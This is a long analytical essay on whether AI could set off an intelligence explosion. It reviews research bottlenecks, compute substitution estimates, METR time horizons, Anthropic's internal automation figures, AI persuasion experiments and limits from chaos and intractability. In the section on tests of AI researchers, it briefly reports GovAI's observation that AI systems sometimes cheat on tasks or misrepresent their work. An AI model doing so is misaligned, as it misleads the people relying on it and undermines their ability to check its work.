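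Tadepalli uses this theory to model AI research. Let *α* be the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *σ* the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If *σ* is below 1, then even with unlimited AI labour, total research effort can't exceed

1 ÷ (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

times what the human staff could manage alone. For three values of *σ*, the limits are:

| Share of tasks AI can do | *σ* = 0 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.61 |
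|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | about 130,000 |

The first column uses Amdahl's law, where every task needs a fixed share of the effort. With an elasticity of 0.5, the tenfold limit becomes a hundredfold limit, because a lot of automated work can partly make up for a shortage of human work. For example, a team without the time to work out which of a hundred designs is best could have AI systems build and test them all.

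Amdahl's tenfold limit is therefore the strictest case, and the real limit could be far looser. Nobody has a good measurement of *σ* for research tasks. Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 comes from a model of how AI would affect the whole economy, and the simulations allow anything from 0 to 0.83.

### Whether thinking can replace computing power

Testing many designs requires many chips, and in a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed. A growing workforce of AI researchers can keep making progress on the same hardware if they can make up for the shortage by designing better experiments. But if every promising idea needs a large test run, most ideas will have to wait for chips.

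Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. If it is above 1, an explosion only requires the returns to research effort, *r*, to be above 1. If it is below 1, the fixed stock of chips limits research effort, and progress could keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as technology advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then already set off an explosion.

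Their method relies on prices. Over the decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company whose inputs are substitutes responds by shifting its budget towards the cheaper one, and these companies did spend a growing share on computing. In the first model, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a 2.58% rise in computing power per employee, an elasticity well above the threshold.

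The second model uses the number of experiments instead of raw computing power. Whitfill and Wu reasoned that researchers need to test ideas at close to the size of the best current models, which kept growing. If the price of computing halves while the largest training run becomes ten times bigger, an experiment at a given fraction of that size costs five times as much. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive compared with researchers, yet companies still devoted a growing share of their budgets to them, as they would with an input they can't do without. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

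The same spending therefore implies that computing power is either easy or impossible to replace, depending on whether the estimate assumes that researchers need more of it as AI models grow. The estimate without that assumption has better data behind it. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and doing so changed it completely.

The data are thin, with only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no annual figures for the computing power that companies used in research. They relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, so the second estimate could be badly wrong, as they acknowledge. Using either result to predict an explosion is also a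 problem, because companies gave each employee more computing power throughout the decade, while an explosion would have perhaps thousands of times as many researchers sharing the same chips.

GovAI calls the evidence mixed on whether small experiments can show what works in the largest models. They may reveal little, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. If experiments at a thousandth of the full size were reliable, the same chips could run a thousand times as many. That gain would come only once, though, and a large enough workforce would eventually run short of chips again. To avoid the shortage permanently, AI systems would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

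### Two conditions for an explosion

In October 2026, Tadepalli modelled how fast AI must improve for its labour to overcome the human bottleneck, leaving experiments aside. AI can improve in *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do at all, and in *efficiency*, how much research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. In the model, an explosion requires both to rise fast enough, and faster growth in one can't make up for slow growth in the other.

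If only efficiency improves, the same chips run more and more AI researchers, but these researchers still do the same kinds of task, and the human staff can't keep up with the rest of the work. If only capability improves, AI systems take over new tasks, but the computing power that runs them is fixed, so each task gets a smaller share. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers. Without those gains, the workforce stays fixed while ideas keep getting harder to find, and progress slows.

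Both conditions take the form of a return that has to exceed 1. The return on efficiency is *r* itself, for which Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07. The return on capability counts doublings of the limit in the table above, and the central estimate is 3.45. It depends on how quickly AI systems are taking over longer tasks:

- Since 2023, the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power for training.
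- METR measures time horizons on 96 tasks for which it has timed skilled people. Judging by the lengths of those tasks, each doubling of the horizon would let AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.
- Combining these figures with the growth in laboratory staff, each doubling of research effort shrinks the human-only share to about two-fifths of its previous size. With an elasticity of 0.61, that raises the limit on research effort about elevenfold, when a doubling would have been enough.

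Setting the elasticity to zero, as in Amdahl's arithmetic, would lower the return on capability from 3.45 to about 1.35, which is still above 1. The central estimate therefore depends much less on tasks being easy to substitute for one another than on the assumption that long tasks are the hard ones to automate. Choosing a research direction might take an expert an afternoon and still be harder for AI than a month of programming. METR also picked its tasks to test AI systems, and the mix of work in a laboratory may be quite different. The 95% range for the return on capability, 0.60 to 8.22, covers uncertainty in the inputs but not these problems.

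Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values of the uncertain inputs. Capability and efficiency both rose fast enough in 49% of them. Only capability did in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%.

The 49% is the share of simulations that produced an explosion, using inputs from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Tadepalli therefore rejects reading it as a forecast of a roughly even chance of an explosion. Different ranges would give a different share, even with no new evidence about AI. The central estimate for efficiency, 1.07, is also so close to 1 that a small change could matter a lot. If research effort has been growing 10% faster than Tadepalli assumes, the estimate falls to 0.97.

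The model also leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure, so it may make an explosion look too easy. But it may also make an explosion look too hard, because it never lets AI take over all of the research and treats an AI system with better judgement than any human as just a more efficient worker.

The speed at which AI systems are becoming more efficient would be the most useful thing to measure. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens in the model, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. Knowing exactly how fast the time horizon is growing would remove almost none.

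AI companies presumably have much of the data. Each could report how much computing power its models need to reach a fixed level of performance, and how much research went into reducing that amount. GovAI also wants data on how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. These figures could replace the one-third ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

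### Training runs, factories and feedback

Some steps take a long time even for a company with plenty of researchers and chips. According to GovAI, the training run for a leading model can last three months or more. If a new model took six months to develop, half for research and half for training, instant research would only double the pace. Waits like this set a minimum time between generations of models.

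Developers can shorten the wait by continuing to improve the same model after its main training run, or by finding training methods that reach a given level of ability sooner. GovAI says it is unclear how much either can help, and found no direct evidence on how much slow processes of this kind hold progress back.

More chips would ease a shortage of computing power, but hardware improvements usually take years of manufacturing and construction. If chips were the bottleneck, AI research would slow to the pace at which companies could build factories and data centres. AI might eventually speed up that construction too, but the resulting intelligence explosion would be slower than one that needs only software.

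Training also needs data. Text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by having a model make many attempts at a problem. A computer checks which attempts succeed, and the model learns from the results. This works best when the check is quick and reliable, but in biology the check may be a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

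AI research gets quick feedback on some questions but not on others. An AI agent can change a small model's training method and see within hours whether its score improves. It may need a large training run to find out whether the change also helps the largest models, and a person to judge whether the score was worth improving. Liu and colleagues warn that a gap between the test and the real goal can steer self-improvement in the wrong direction, and that errors can build up from one round to the next. A loop with poor feedback could therefore run very quickly without making progress.

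### What the companies reported in 2026

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work under human supervision, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This is the best-known measure of how much AI research AI already does. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. One instance of Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and another rated how far AI had taken it over. Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

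Tadepalli notes that Anthropic weighted the tasks by the staff time spent on them, so Amdahl's formula can give a rough estimate of how much the 26% could speed up research. If that work took no time and the rest went on as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed of research, the remaining 74% would also have to speed up by about half. That is plausible if AI is helping with nearly everything, but most of the gain would then come from assistance, with people still involved at each step.

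METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled is consistent with this. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that AI mainly helped researchers do their work and could not yet make highly significant contributions of its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life". METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration.

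The estimated doubling is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. When METR included other developers' models in the benchmark analysis, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so seeing it would not necessarily have settled the matter.

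How widely a company uses AI is a poor guide to how much AI has sped up its research. According to GovAI, OpenAI reports using AI assistance in nearly all parts of the company, and Google reports using it in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. Both statements could be true even if AI had sped up the research very little. If AI made every step 10% faster, the research as a whole would be only 10% faster.

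GovAI concludes that automating AI research has not yet raised productivity enough to set off an intelligence explosion, though the gains from newer systems are probably approaching that level.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies, and concludes that it is too weak to forecast how automated AI research will develop. The AI developer Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that recursive self-improvement, which it defines as a system designing and developing its own successor without human help, is "not inevitable".

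### Tests of AI researchers

Direct tests of AI systems suggest where bottlenecks remain. GovAI describes an automated pipeline that came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper, which passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference, so the result shows that AI can get through every step of a research project, but not that it does each step as well as a good researcher.

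AI systems are still weak at finding faults in research code. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. GovAI adds that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so a company that relied on them would need someone to check it. By Amdahl's law, the time people spend on these checks and repairs limits how fast the whole loop can run.

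The most encouraging result for believers in an intelligence explosion comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which was designed to measure how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they program. The model being tested could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The test used eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data, and allowed each attempt up to 40 hours of computing time on a single chip. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard.

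The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an earlier test at Anthropic, in which Claude's success rate at choosing the next step in difficult research sessions rose from 51% to 64% in five months.

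These results bear on the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two models, because they show that better judgement can partly substitute for extra computing power. If a researcher can reach the same result in half the computing time, a fixed stock of chips can produce twice as many results. Recent models have mostly become quicker at reaching good results. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models on these problems has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before, but the quality of their final results, measured against the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months throughout.

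Jaffe and Sherburn put their efficiency trend into an existing forecasting model to see what would happen if it continued, a substitution they call naive. The probability of a singularity driven by better research judgement alone rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They designed the problems to give quick feedback and be easy to check, so the trend may not hold for research that needs a three-month training run to show whether an idea works.

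## What more computing power and capability buy on real tasks

Even if AI research got past every bottleneck and each generation of systems had ten times the effective computing power of the last, we still wouldn't know how much better those systems would be at the tasks people want done. In several fields with long records, performance has risen by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing power. Thorstad cites this pattern as one of his reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion.

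### Exponential inputs and steady gains

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected figures on computing power and performance in five fields:

| Field | Measure | Gain per tenfold rise in computing power | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% |
| Go programs | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
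| US weather forecasts, three days ahead | Average temperature error | 0.33°F less | 94% |
| Predicting how proteins fold | Match to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| BP's exploratory offshore wells | Drilling success rate | 43 percentage points | 85% |

If each player in a chess game has ten possible moves at every turn, a program that searches four moves ahead has 10,000 positions to evaluate, and one that searches six moves ahead has a million. A computer that is ten times as fast can therefore search only one move further. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the length, width and height of each block takes eight times as much computation.

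The evidence is uneven. For protein folding, Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers but could work out the computing power behind only five systems. They had hoped to study four oil companies but had usable data only for BP. The BP result also accounts for drilling getting harder as the company used up the easier sites, which lowered its success rate by 14 percentage points a year for a given amount of computing. At those rates, BP had to double its computing power roughly every year to keep its success rate from falling.

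The last column of the table probably overstates hardware's contribution, because algorithms also improved over the same years. One study that Thompson and colleagues cite found that a modern chess program running on a 1994 desktop computer would have played as well as Garry Kasparov, then the world champion.

Language models follow a similar pattern. Their error in predicting the next word falls as a power law in the computing power used for training. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) accept in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this means diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.05, close to the first published estimate, ten times the computing power cuts the error by 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the computing power.

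The figures from the five fields end in 2021 or earlier, and some of the trends had little room left even then, since the best protein predictions already scored 92 out of 100. Weather services have since adopted machine-learning models that produce a forecast with far less computation than the old simulations. AI developers now train models by rewarding correct answers as well as by predicting text, and they let models reason for longer before answering. A new method can start a new trend, so the old trends are a poor guide to how far progress can go. They are better evidence that returns tend to diminish while a field keeps the same method.

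### Felten's argument from chess

In 2018, the computer scientist Edward Felten used the chess record to argue against Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He noted on the blog of Princeton's centre for information technology policy that computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold without making people ten billion times happier. People value computers for their contribution to things like health, where each doubling of computing power brings only a modest improvement.

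Felten then supposed that designing machines is like playing chess, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence, *I*, produce only linear gains in its skill as a designer. Intelligence would grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

d*I*/d*t* = *k* log *I*.

For example, if a machine with an intelligence of 10 gains 1 unit a year, it will gain 2 units a year when it reaches 100 and 3 when it reaches 1,000. Going from 10 to 100 takes about 55 years, and going from 100 to 1,000 takes another 340. In the long run, intelligence grows like *t* log *t*, where *t* is time. This is only slightly faster than linear growth, so there is no explosion.

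Felten thought it very plausible, though not certain, that machine design has returns like these. His assumption looks weakest when the gains are in efficiency. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^*λ* in Jones's equation but adds only a fixed amount in Felten's. His argument is stronger against Good's original idea, in which each machine is more intelligent than the last rather than more efficient.

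### The choice of scale

The main reply to Felten is that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, with 400 points for every tenfold difference. Ord points out that people who describe progress in computer chess as linear could just as well call it exponential. The programs that Thompson and colleagues studied gained an average of 37.6 points a year, which means they became 24% stronger each year.

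A player who keeps improving against an opponent who doesn't would have these results:

| Rating lead | 0 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative strength | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expected share of the points | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

The rating rises steadily, relative strength grows exponentially and the score flattens out, although all three describe the same games.

Felten's argument should use whichever scale determines how quickly the next machine arrives. In the chess data, ten times the computing power added 242 rating points, which makes a program about four times as strong, so strength rose roughly as computing power to the power of 0.6. If the speed of machine design behaved like strength instead of like a rating, the growth exponent *p* would be about 0.6. Starting from the same 1 unit a year, intelligence would go from 10 to 100 in 38 years and from 100 to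 1,000 in another 93. That is much faster than in Felten's version, but it isn't an explosion because *p* is still below 1. The reply shows that his conclusion depends on the scale, but changing the scale doesn't automatically reverse it.

A scale can make an ordinary success look infinite. For example, the average time between failures becomes infinite when accuracy reaches 100%. Ord compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics. Early equations for a black hole gave an infinity at its outer edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates.

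### How small gains compound

The time between failures does matter in practice, because many useful tasks have a lot of steps. Suppose a system gets each step right with probability *q*, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is *q*^*n*, so it has even odds of finishing a task of

*n* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln *q*

steps. At 99% reliability per step, that is 69 steps. At 99.9% it is about 693, and at 99.99% about 6,930.

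The benefit of higher reliability depends on the length of the task. Raising the success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes almost no difference to a one-step task, but it raises the chance of completing a 500-step task from 0.7% to 61%. With 10,000 steps, a system with either rate almost always fails.

If a system's error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5% and then to 0.25%, accuracy seems to be levelling off, but the length of task that the system can complete doubles each time. This apparent levelling off is the illusion in the title of Sinha and colleagues' paper, "The Illusion of Diminishing Returns". However, if halving the error rate takes ten times the computing power, then so does doubling the length of the task.

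Sinha and colleagues tested how long language models could carry out a task without a mistake when it needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one of the words, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even for the best model, which had 32 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training), the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models lasted much longer, with no sign of diminishing returns, but the study tested at most four sizes of each model, so a levelling-off would have been hard to spot.

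The formula overestimated these models' performance because their accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because of their own earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors in later turns, and making the models larger did not solve the problem. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected.

Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every step is equally reliable, GPT-5 got about 99.99% of steps right and Claude 4 Sonnet about 99.95%, so a difference of about 0.04 percentage points was enough for GPT-5 to handle a task five times as long. All of these models are now more than a year old, and adding numbers is much simpler than most work.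 On real tasks, workers can also often notice and fix their mistakes, which this calculation ignores.

### The latest time horizons

METR's time horizon measures something similar on more realistic tasks, mostly in software. The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

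These figures show no sign of diminishing returns, but they are consistent with very small gains in reliability. If a model has a 50% chance of finishing a 40-hour task and is equally likely to fail at any point, it has a 1.7% chance of failing in each hour's worth of work. Reducing that to 0.9% is enough to double its horizon.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were almost as easy for AI as tasks that take 2 minutes. A tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier progress may look more impressive than it was, but today's best models have time horizons far beyond 30 minutes.

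Another problem is that few people have been timed doing long tasks. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much more trustworthy than the claim that a model can do exactly a week's work.

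The new measurements also included tasks that depend on judgement, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ord suggests that performance on tasks like these, where developers have no automatic check to train against, might level off even with unlimited computing power.

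### Political persuasion

Returns to model size have clearly flattened in single-message political persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, ran an experiment with 25,982 American adults in the spring of 2024. Some read a short argument, no longer than 250 words, for a position on one of ten political issues. Either a language model (the experiment used 24 of them) or a human researcher had written it. Others gave their opinion without reading anything.

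A message from a language model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. In the main analysis, each tenfold increase in model size added about 2.9 points, but the curve that best fitted the data flattened for the largest models. On that curve, increasing a model's size from 300 billion parameters to 30 trillion would add only 1.25 points. Two of the best models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. Larger models may have done better mainly because they more often wrote a coherent message on the right topic, and the best models already did that every time.

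Conversation is a better test of persuasion than a short message, which gives a persuader little to work with. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 models. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a written message. Ten times the training computation added 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, and a hundred times would add 3.2 if the trend continued. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, more than the projected gain from a hundredfold increase in computation.

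Newer models have overtaken human persuaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that conversations with AI raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for campaign videos. However, the videos lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, and people couldn't argue with them.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, paid them to prepare and offered cash prizes. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its lead was 4.1 points even after many of the debaters had practised against the AI and studied its replies.

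The lead disappeared when the experimenters limited the AI to the debaters' writing speed and message length. Without those limits, it replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The AI's advantage in these conversations therefore seems to have come mostly from supplying more information, not from finding better arguments than the champion debaters.

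Adding more factual claims also has diminishing returns, since persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims in a conversation. Without the limits, the AI made about 37 claims instead of 12 and was 4.2 points more persuasive. If the pattern continued, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and at some point people would stop reading.

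Most of the effect also wore off. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically significant.

### When the reward depends on beating rivals

Even a small effect can decide a close contest. One extra point of support is enough to win an election that a campaign would otherwise lose by half a point. A side that alone has the better AI may therefore win every close race. If both sides have it, their gains may largely cancel out, but each still has to pay for it to avoid falling behind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that the companies supplying the AI might then gain influence, since they could decide which positions it will argue for.

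Competition can therefore justify spending heavily on small improvements. An AI company might spend ten times as much on a slightly better model because the best model attracts most of the customers. This supports Vinge's view that competition would keep development going, but it doesn't make the next model arrive any sooner. An intelligence explosion depends on how much useful research a model can do, and a lead over a rival doesn't increase that amount. A small gain in reliability could increase it a lot, because a research project has many steps that all have to go right. The gain would help much less if the hardest part of the project were deciding what to work on.

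## Problems that more intelligence does not solve

Some problems would stay hard even for a system that never made a mistake and always chose the right thing to work on. Ord points out that an optimal reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world, could still lose a game that favoured the other side, and might find chaotic systems or other agents impossible to predict. In Connect Four, for example, the first player can always force a win, so even a perfect second player loses to anyone who has memorised the right moves.

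### Chaos

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. It may follow exact laws with no randomness, but anyone who measures its state slightly wrongly will eventually predict it badly. If the error doubles every *d* days, then making the first measurement *F* times more precise extends the forecast by

*d* × log₂ *F* days.

If forecast errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by about 20 days, because 1,000 is roughly 2^10. Measurements a million times more accurate extend it by about 40 days.

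*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) illustrates how measurement error limits prediction with a number that is squared and then reduced by 1.9 every second. Starting from 0.5, the sequence runs −1.65, 0.82, −1.22 and so on. If the number is a position in metres and the first measurement is off by a ten-billionth of a metre, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. A measurement a million times as precise extends it to 74 seconds. Even a measurement precise to the Planck length, below which physicists think no measurement is possible, would extend it to only about two and a half minutes.

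The paper concludes that machines with vastly more computing power might be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning, but this doesn't follow for every kind of prediction. Anyone can predict, without measuring precisely, that the sequence will always stay between −2 and 2. Similarly, a forecaster in London can be confident that July next year will be warmer than January without knowing whether it will rain on 5 July.

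### Whether weather forecasts have a fixed horizon

In ordinary chaotic systems, better measurements always let us forecast further ahead. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that weather forecasts, by contrast, fail after a certain time however small the initial error.

*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains the argument with a simple sum. Weather models divide the air into blocks and treat the air inside each block as uniform. Suppose a model forecasts storms accurately for seven days, and its only source of error is the size of its blocks. Smaller blocks confine the error to smaller movements of air, but errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. If errors grow twice as fast each time the blocks halve in size, the first halving adds 3.5 days to the forecast, the second adds 1.75, and so on. Infinitely many halvings would extend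 the forecast to only 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days.

| Times the error or block size has halved | Ordinary chaos, errors doubling every two days | Lorenz's 1969 argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 7 days |
| 1 | 9 days | 10.5 days |
| 3 | 13 days | 13.1 days |
| 10 | 27 days | 13.99 days |
| 100 | 207 days | 14 days |

Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid motion have this property. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's own model is that he based it on equations for two-dimensional flow. In later simulations, the horizon was a little longer, at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

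Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested whether small errors must ruin every weather forecast after about two weeks. If so, no starting conditions should let GraphCast, an AI weather model, produce a good forecast a month ahead. To look for exceptions, they took the best available estimate of the weather at 732 times in 2020 and adjusted each one to make GraphCast's forecast match what happened afterwards. This reduced ten-day forecast errors by 86% on average. For 61 of the starting times, they matched the forecasts to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33.

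Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because finding the starting points required knowing the outcome. The forecasts could still show that good starting points exist, but the adjustments might have compensated for GraphCast's faults instead of correcting the estimate of the initial weather. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting points to a second model, Pangu-Weather, its four-day forecast errors fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

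Vonich and Hakim (2026) have since become less confident in their interpretation. In a November paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, they left the starting points alone and adjusted GraphCast instead. This removed 76% of the error over ten days, almost as much as the 79% they removed by adjusting the starting points. If either change can produce a similar improvement, we can't tell from the improvement which of the two was wrong. Adjusting the model separately for each day removed 87%, but they acknowledge this might be overfitting, where a model matches one particular stretch of weather without learning anything general. They now say it is uncertain whether the 30-day result shows that the atmosphere is predictable for longer than Lorenz thought.

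*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI weather models forecast well partly because their training data leave out the small, fast movements through which Lorenz's errors spread. The models learn how those movements affect large weather systems on average, without the rapid growth in error. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward a day at a time forecast skilfully for 9.3 days. The version that moves an hour at a time managed only 2.0 days, and its errors grew in a way closer to what Lorenz described. The hourly version also feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often, which may explain part of the difference. But in a simpler test system, forecasts also got worse when the training data included the missing small-scale variables. A long-lasting forecast from a model of this kind is therefore weak evidence that the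 real atmosphere has no fixed limit on how far ahead it can be forecast.

The best reply to the argument from chaos is that people can often forecast something easier. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. The model was about as good as the leading physics-based system overall, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. A farmer couldn't use it to find out whether a particular afternoon will be dry, but it might help with deciding what to plant.

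Control can also replace prediction. Someone balancing a broom on one hand doesn't know which way it would fall, but can keep it upright with small corrections. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann hoped to handle unstable processes this way. This approach requires enough influence over the system, which people have over a broom but mostly lack over the weather.

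### Intractable problems

Other problems have a definite answer that nobody can find in time. A lock with *n* on-off switches has 2^*n* possible settings, so each extra switch doubles the work of trying them all. If a computer can try every setting of 60 switches in a year, a computer a million times as fast can handle only 80 switches in that time, because a million is about 2^20.

Problems where the work grows less steeply benefit much more from the same increase:

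| How the work grows with size *n* | Largest problem solved in a year | With a million times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 60 | 60 million |
| *n*² | 60 | 60,000 |
| *n*³ | 60 | 6,000 |
| 2^*n* | 60 | 80 |

The writer Ramez Naam has used this kind of reasoning to argue against a rapid intelligence explosion. He supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. Gwern objects that the AI could do better by copying itself, and that Naam has assumed a fixed amount of computing power. The first objection is enough to reject Naam's figure, although each improvement could still be harder to design than the last.

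According to the broader argument, most important problems are intractable, so a more intelligent machine could solve only slightly larger ones, which would bring only slightly larger rewards with few lasting consequences. Gwern disputes every step. One objection is that computer scientists usually classify problems by their worst cases, and ordinary cases may be much easier. The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest route through every city on a list. Most computer scientists believe that the work needed to solve its worst cases grows exponentially with the number of cities. Yet programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

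Engineers can also make a problem easier by changing the surroundings. Warehouse operators mark their floors so that robots can always locate themselves without having to see as well as a person. Small improvements can also bring large rewards, as in close elections. A delivery company that cuts the last 1–2% of waste from its routes gains a major advantage if its competitors' profit margins are only a few per cent.

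These replies are strong for logistics but weaker for cryptography. Code designers look for problems that are hard in almost every case, and an attacker usually gains nothing from a key that is nearly right. But attackers often avoid the mathematics. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency has intercepted computers in the post, tapped fibre-optic cables and obtained private keys through legal orders. A superintelligent spy might not need to solve the mathematical problem either.

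### What AI did to two codes

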